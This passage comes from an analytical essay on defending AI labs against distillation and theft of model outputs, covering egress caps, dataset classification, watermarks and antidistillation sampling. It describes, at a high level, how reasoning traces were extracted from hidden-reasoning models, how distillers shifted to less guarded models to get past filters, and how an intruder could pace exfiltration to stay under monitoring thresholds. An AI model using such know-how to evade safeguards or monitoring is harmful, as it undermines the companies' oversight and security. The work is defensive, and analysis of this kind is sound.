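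Anthropic has also built classifiers that look for patterns across requests. One request for careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set. When the company is confident it has found such a campaign, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts.

Filters on dangerous subjects can also hinder distillation. Zhipu tried to collect cyber skills from Claude Fable but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. The protection that filters provide therefore depends partly on the least guarded model of similar ability.

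The third defense is to hide the reasoning and show customers only a summary. In early July, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. They found that their attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged their report. OpenAI has added a check that withholds answers that appear to expose reasoning. It also reports that the success rate of extraction fell from 54.0% to 0.2% in its own test.

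A drop from 54% to 0.2% would be a large improvement. Collecting 1,000 traces, the number used in *s1*, takes about 1,850 attempts at the higher rate and 500,000 at the lower one. But Alibaba sent six times that many requests on its busiest day, so extraction at the lower rate is expensive and conspicuous but still possible. The test also covers only the attacks OpenAI thought to include.

None of these defenses covers text that a legitimate customer has already received. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors had got them from services that pass requests to the model and keep a copy. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to harvest such conversations. Companies can partly address this by sharing what they find, as OpenAI did with the Frontier Model Forum and the US government. The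 agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers.

### Internal training sets and public answers

If outsiders can already collect a model's answers, a company might wonder whether its internal training data needs a cap. The two kinds of text can differ a good deal, even when the same model writes both:

| | Answers from a public API | Internal training set |
|---|---|---|
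| Reasoning | Usually a summary | May include every step |
| Restricted subjects | Filters block many requests | May include answers that the filters would block |
| Selection | The collector has to choose prompts and discard weak answers | The company's staff have already done both |
| Form | Thousands of accounts over weeks or months | Possibly a single file |
| Checks | Account enforcement and classifiers | Security inside the company |

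The last two rows matter most to an intruder. Under the reference cap, an intruder could take the 16 GB post-training set from one place in six days, without opening an account or sending a suspicious prompt. The February campaigns needed 24,000 accounts and, at the assumed length, collected eight times as much text, though some of it was probably useless for training.

The value of the full reasoning is less certain, since the results of OpenAI's transfer study and Javaheri and colleagues' experiments conflict on whether its advantage remains after reinforcement learning. For ordinary programming or mathematics, a well-funded developer may therefore get nearly as far with public answers as with an internal set.

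Restricted subjects are different because the public filters try to block those answers. For instance, the examples of forbidden uses that Anthropic generated to train its classifiers may include text that no customer could get from the API. But the filters give limited protection. Anthropic found that a student model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject.

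A company with a public model therefore gains little by capping the total volume of its internal outputs, but it has good reason to guard particular files. It could keep the forbidden examples in the enclave and train the classifiers there, so only the finished classifiers leave.

### Models that the public can't query

Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public. That is weak evidence of security, because people without access can't query the models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a still more capable model that the company disclosed in August. Outsiders can't collect an unreleased model's answers through an API, so they would have to get its outputs from inside the company or from someone it trusts with access.

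For a model of this kind kept in an enclave, the reference cap limits all outputs over the line to 1 TB a year. A collection as large as Alibaba's would exceed that limit, taking more than 14 months to send even if it used the whole cap. Smaller collections could still leave, including one the size of Zhipu's or the 20 MB set from *s1*.

The low volume of permitted traffic also makes theft easier to notice. Suppose the company's own work sends out 0.5 GB a day. An intruder who uses the rest of the reference cap can take a 16 GB training set in about a week, but traffic that week will be more than five times its normal level. If he adds only 10% to normal traffic to avoid attention, he can take 50 MB a day and needs 320 days. On a public API, the same 50 MB would go unnoticed among terabytes of customers' answers. The 20 MB set remains a problem because he could take it within ten hours even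 at the slow rate.

A model that a company offers only to selected partners falls between an internal model and a public one. The cap has to be high enough to let the partners' answers through, and any partner could save those answers or lose control of an account. With a few dozen partners, the company can still know each one and investigate an unexplained rise in use, but both get harder as the number of partners grows.

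Once the company releases the model to the public, the cap no longer keeps the model's ordinary answers from competitors, who may start collecting them soon after. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

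## How can the outputs themselves be guarded?

A company can guard its teacher model's outputs much as it guards weights, by judging how sensitive each dataset is and restricting who handles it. It shouldn't judge a dataset's risk by size, though that works well for weights, because a few megabytes of selected solutions can teach a student model a great deal. The company can also mark its text so that it can recognise models trained on it, or alter the text so that models learn poorly from it.

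Algorithmic insights, the know-how that makes training more efficient, share this problem. RAND found that they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. These insights are worth roughly a threefold increase in computing power each year, so a few stolen pages could save a rival a lot of time.

### Measuring sensitivity without counting bytes

A laboratory could classify a dataset by four properties in addition to its size. Companies and researchers have used all four for other purposes, but no laboratory appears to have published a rule for classifying its internal training sets by any of them.

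| Measure | Existing use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's capability | Deciding which models' weights need the most protection | A strong teacher also writes trivial text |
| Reasoning traces | Hiding them from API customers | Reinforcement learning can make up for missing traces |
| Subject matter | Filtering public answers | Harmless-looking text can pass on skills and traits |
| Gain in a test student | OpenAI's study of cyber skills, academic experiments | The result depends on the student and its later training |

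The easiest way to label outputs is by the teacher model's capability, because the company knows it before the teacher writes anything. This is a sensible default, but it would give a page-quality score from 0 to 5 the same label as a worked exploit from the same teacher. Subject filters are more precise, but they can't completely clear a dataset, because students have picked up a teacher's preferences from lists of numbers when both were built from the same starting model.

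The company can measure the risk more directly by training a test student. It takes an open model, tests it, fine-tunes it on a sample of the data and tests it again. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *TextSeal* while studying watermarks. Their student, an open model with 3 billion parameters, improved from 64.5% to 77.6% on primary-school mathematics after fine-tuning on about 15 MB of unwatermarked reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. Those traces would take eight minutes to leave the enclave under the reference cap.

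A tester would also need a control student, trained the same way on text from a model that anyone can download. Otherwise the score includes improvement that the thief could get without stealing anything. A random sample can also understate what a thief would gain from the best part of a set. In *s1*, selected examples helped the student more than twice as much as random ones.

The test should also include reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning, because Javaheri and colleagues found that a dataset that looks harmless at first may not be. This makes the test much more expensive, which probably limits it to the largest or most worrying datasets.

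*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate, for each token, whether training on it would make a stand-in student better or worse at a chosen test. The method uses these estimates to alter a teacher's text, but adding them up over a dataset could give a rough score without any training. The estimates assume a very small training step, so someone would have to check how well the score predicts the result of a full run.

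### What the current frameworks cover

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a model, according to the SL5 Task Force. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists model distillation and model extraction among the attacks specific to AI, which treats distillation as something an attacker does to a model. RAND's five security levels grade the protection of weights and don't have a separate level for a company's own teacher dataset.

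The SL5 standard counts outputs that could help someone distill a model among its critical assets, but its screening rules cover only incoming data. Its limits on outgoing data concern volume, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing reasoning traces to save bandwidth, not because the reasoning is sensitive. Neither set of controls has a rule for classifying a teacher dataset or deciding what protection a distilled student needs. The standard also calls for other controls when outputs are too large for a cap, but doesn't specify them.

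Anthropic's (2026) overview of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for managing the risks of more capable models, lists planned security measures that date from October 2024 and are not binding. They require several people to authorize access to weights, and they include data classification and different clearance levels for sensitive assets such as training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run). Teacher datasets would fit under these measures, but the overview doesn't mention them or distilled students.

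A separate Anthropic whitepaper describes "confidential inference", in which special hardware keeps data encrypted whenever it is outside the protected part of a machine. This method covers a model's inputs and outputs as well as its weights, but it protects the outputs because they are the user's private data. The same hardware could protect a teacher dataset if the company decided to treat that text as its own secret too.

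*Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026) gives the clearest statement that outputs need protection. It argues that protecting a model involves more than protecting its weight files, because internal representations and repeated detailed outputs can also have substantial security value. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal circulated for comment that expires after six months and has no official standing.

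### Handling a teacher dataset as a secret

Most of the necessary controls already exist for weights, so a company could extend them to its most sensitive datasets without inventing much.

**Approval by two people.** Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation choose which actions need two people, and they suggest enforcing the rule with cryptography. The company can split the key that unlocks a dataset into two parts, neither of which reveals anything about the key on its own. Suppose the key is 1011. One person gets a random string, 0110, and the other gets 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random string differ. Comparing the two parts in the same way gives back 1011. Real keys are much longer but are split the same way.

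**Outputs can be encrypted until they reach the right machine.** The SL5 standard requires the processors in an enclave to support remote attestation, which means they can prove what they are and which software they run. A data provider can check this proof before sending anything sensitive. If the receiving cluster had similar processors, the teacher's enclave could encrypt each dataset so that only those processors could decrypt it, and a copy taken in transit would be useless.

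Anthropic plans automated alerts for access to weights and other valuable intellectual property, and decoys such as fake model weights that no honest employee has a reason to open. A fake training set with an attractive name could also be a decoy. Logs of outgoing datasets would help investigate a suspected theft, because a watermark in a suspect's model is much easier to detect when the company knows exactly which text he could have taken.

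**Need-to-know access.** The SL5 standard divides staff into five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. A team that trains a student model on chip design doesn't need to read another team's cyber exercises. Some researchers may not need to read the text, since they can submit a training run and see only its results.

**A security level for the receiving cluster.** A dataset is only as secure as the least secure place that holds a copy. A company could send its most sensitive datasets to a separate training cluster with its own cap on outgoing data, instead of releasing them into the wider SL5 network. That cap could be very low if the student model stays there and only test scores come out. At 10 MB a day, a 16 GB post-training set would take more than four years to leave. The best 20 MB would still take only two days, so the low cap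 helps protect the bulk of the set but not its most valuable part.

These rules would slow research, and a second signature on every file would soon become a formality. A company would do better to exempt routine jobs, such as small models rewriting web pages, and apply the strict rules only to reasoning traces from its best model and to outputs on dangerous subjects.

### Should a student inherit its teacher's protection?

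The SL5 standard defines covered models by their capability, so a student model distilled from one needs the highest protection only if its own capabilities pass the organisation's threshold.

The alternative is to cover every student of a covered model. This is safer when tests are unreliable. A small student may score poorly on a broad test and still match its teacher in one dangerous skill, and a thief can improve it with reinforcement learning after the company has tested it. But used alone, this rule would cover far too many models. Most of a company's models may have learned something from its best one, including classifiers that have seen only its scores, and any students of those models would be covered too. Few clusters could operate under the tight caps that so many small models would need.

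A reasonable compromise is to give each student its teacher's protection until it passes a test. The test should cover the abilities that led the company to guard the teacher, and the testers should first train the student further, as a thief would. They should then compare it with the best model anyone can download, because the thief could start from that instead. On the browser-exploit tasks, for example, Kimi K3 averaged 32% and the leading American models 76%. A student that reached 35% would give a thief little that isn't already available, while one that reached 60% would give him most of what the guarded models offer. Between those scores the company has to use judgment, and it should repeat the comparison as open models improve.

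If a student keeps its protection, the dataset that trained it needs the same protection, because a thief could use it to train another student. The dataset may need protection even when the student can be released. A student with 1 billion parameters may score below the threshold because it is too small to learn the skill, while the same dataset could take a 70-billion-parameter student over it.

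### Watermarks that carry over to students

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text that only someone with a secret key can detect. Developers designed watermarks to identify text written by AI, but some, which researchers call radioactive, also leave a trace in models trained on that text.

In one common method, before the teacher picks a token, a program combines the last two tokens with the secret key and uses the result to mark a quarter of the vocabulary as "green". It then adds 3 to the logit of every green token, which multiplies its odds by about 20. If the chance of picking a green token was 25%, it rises to about 87%. The green list changes with every pair of preceding tokens, so readers don't notice a preference for particular words. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. Ordinary text has about 25 in every 100 tokens, and fewer than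 one in a million 100-token texts would have 48 or more by chance.

A student trained on this text picks up a slight preference for green tokens in the same contexts. The preference is usually too weak to find in a single answer, but it shows up over many tokens. If a student picks green tokens 26% of the time instead of 25%, then over 225,000 tokens it picks 2,250 more green tokens than expected, or about 11 standard deviations.

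Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested this with 100,000 instructions and answers written by a Llama 2 model. They fine-tuned a Llama 1 model with 7 billion parameters on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The table shows how much marked text was enough for detection, and how likely such a result would be if the student had never seen any:

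| What the teacher's owner has | Marked share of training data | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The student's raw predictions and a record of the marked text it used | 1% | under 1 in 10^30 |
| The student's answers and a record of the marked text it used | 1% | under 1 in 10^10 |
| The student's raw predictions only | 5% | under 1 in 100,000 |
| The student's answers only | 10% | about 1 in 100,000 or less |

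Watermarking the training data had no significant effect on the student's quality. The student's average score on four benchmarks stayed between 15.5 and 15.9 whether none, some or all of the data was watermarked. However, the detection test wrongly flagged models that had not been trained on watermarked text when the researchers counted repeated phrases more than once, or counted tokens that the model might have copied from a watermarked prompt.

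Several things weaken the trace. A second round of fine-tuning on human text raised the probability of getting the result by chance from 10^−15 to 10^−8, which is still strong evidence. Computing the green list from four preceding tokens instead of two nearly destroyed the trace, because a student rarely sees the same four tokens often enough to learn the preference. Detection also worked poorly when a student was tested in a different language from its training data. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), however, reports that students lose a learned watermark after fine-tuning on normal text. Both findings may be right, since a student can stop writing visibly marked text and still have a faint bias that appears over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

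Newer watermarks are designed not to change the teacher's text. A model normally uses a random number to pick each token from its probabilities. These watermarks compute that number from the key and the preceding tokens instead, so on average each token keeps its original probability. Sander, Chang and colleagues tested three of them on mathematical reasoning traces, including SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini. All three carried over to students trained on the marked traces, and those students did about as well as students trained on unmarked ones. The strongest result had a less than 1 in 10^109 probability of occurring by chance. However, the conditions were very favourable for detection, because the researchers could read the student's raw predictions and had the exact traces it had learned from.

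Watermarks of this kind are now spreading for legal reasons. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act, with no practical effect on the text's quality. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says this applies to new models launched in the EU from 2 August. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude's watermark as a version of SynthID's, so it may also leave a trace in models distilled from Claude. Android Authority reports that the watermark is hard to detect in short samples and weaker in factual passages, where the model has fewer words to choose from.

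Li and colleagues also found a way to leave a mark on a student model that receives only scores from its teacher. The teacher secretly rewards certain methods, such as solving a geometry problem with coordinates instead of a classical proof. If an answer is good enough, the teacher adds 5% of the scale to its score when the student used the preferred method and subtracts 5% when it used the other one. Over many rounds of training, the student starts to use the preferred methods more often.

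In tests that used a single preference, the marking changed students' accuracy by between −0.3 and +2.1 percentage points. In two settings that used several preferences at once, the audit flagged all 8 marked students and none of the 40 unmarked ones. Forty is a small sample for a test that might support an accusation of theft, because an audit with a false-alarm rate as high as 7% could also flag none of them.

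A watermark helps a company prove that somebody trained a model on its data, but it doesn't stop the data from leaving. The company can only check for the watermark if it can use the model, so watermarks are more useful against commercial rivals than against a government that keeps its model secret. A company could also give each internal dataset its own watermark key. If a trace of the watermark turned up in an outsider's model, the key would show which dataset had leaked and narrow down who had access to it.

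### Text that is harder to learn from

Antidistillation sampling alters the teacher's choice of tokens so that its reasoning remains useful to a reader but harms a student that trains on it. Savani and colleagues don't know which student a distiller will use, so they work with a stand-in, a small model that they call the proxy:

1. They measure the proxy's loss on a chosen test and calculate which small change to its weights would raise that loss fastest.
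2. They make a second copy of the proxy and apply a little of that change, which makes it slightly worse at the test.
3. Each time the teacher is about to pick a token, they compare how likely the damaged copy and the original are to write each candidate.
4. They raise the teacher's chance of picking the tokens that the damaged copy favours.

The method relies on a symmetry. If damaging the proxy makes it more likely to write a token, then training the proxy on that token moves it toward the damage. In symbols, the teacher picks each token with a chance proportional to

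exp(ln *p* / *τ* + *λd*)

where *p* is the teacher's own probability, *τ* is the usual setting for randomness, *d* measures how much more the damaged copy favours the token, and *λ* sets the strength of the effect. For instance, suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.60 and "then" 0.40, with *τ* at 1. If *λd* is 0 for "so" and 1 for "then", the weights become 0.60 and 1.09, and the teacher now picks "then" 64% of the time. Both words make sense to a reader, but the altered choice trains the student slightly in the wrong direction.

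Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher, with a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. In mathematics, the teacher could still score 70% while its traces left the student worse than before distillation. When they simply made the teacher's choices more random, its score had to fall to 20% before its traces did as much harm.

Critics have found problems with both the text the method produces and the protection it gives. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows that the method can make a teacher switch languages partway through its reasoning and still give the right final answer. A test that checks only final answers would miss this, but it matters to a customer who wants to read the steps. Strange passages can also alert a distiller, who can then discard or repair them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to avoid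 this by altering only a few influential parts of each trace and penalizing the risk of detection.

A more serious problem is that students can largely recover through reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues applied the method at strengths that cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Students trained on the spoiled text did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning, those from the two milder settings had almost caught up with students trained on clean text. They also did better than a model that had reinforcement learning but no distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, mainly because the teacher had become very bad at the task. The student had only half a billion parameters, so the result might differ for larger models, but even the mildest setting lowered the teacher's quality more than most companies would accept.

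Degrading the text makes even less sense for internal training sets, because it would harm the company's own student. The company writes this data to be as easy to learn from as possible, which also helps a thief's student. The company probably couldn't write text that harms other models but spares its own, since Savani and colleagues' method worked on a Llama student although they had tuned it on a Qwen proxy. If the company used extra reinforcement learning to repair its student, the thief could do the same. Encryption and access rules keep the text from the thief without changing its quality.
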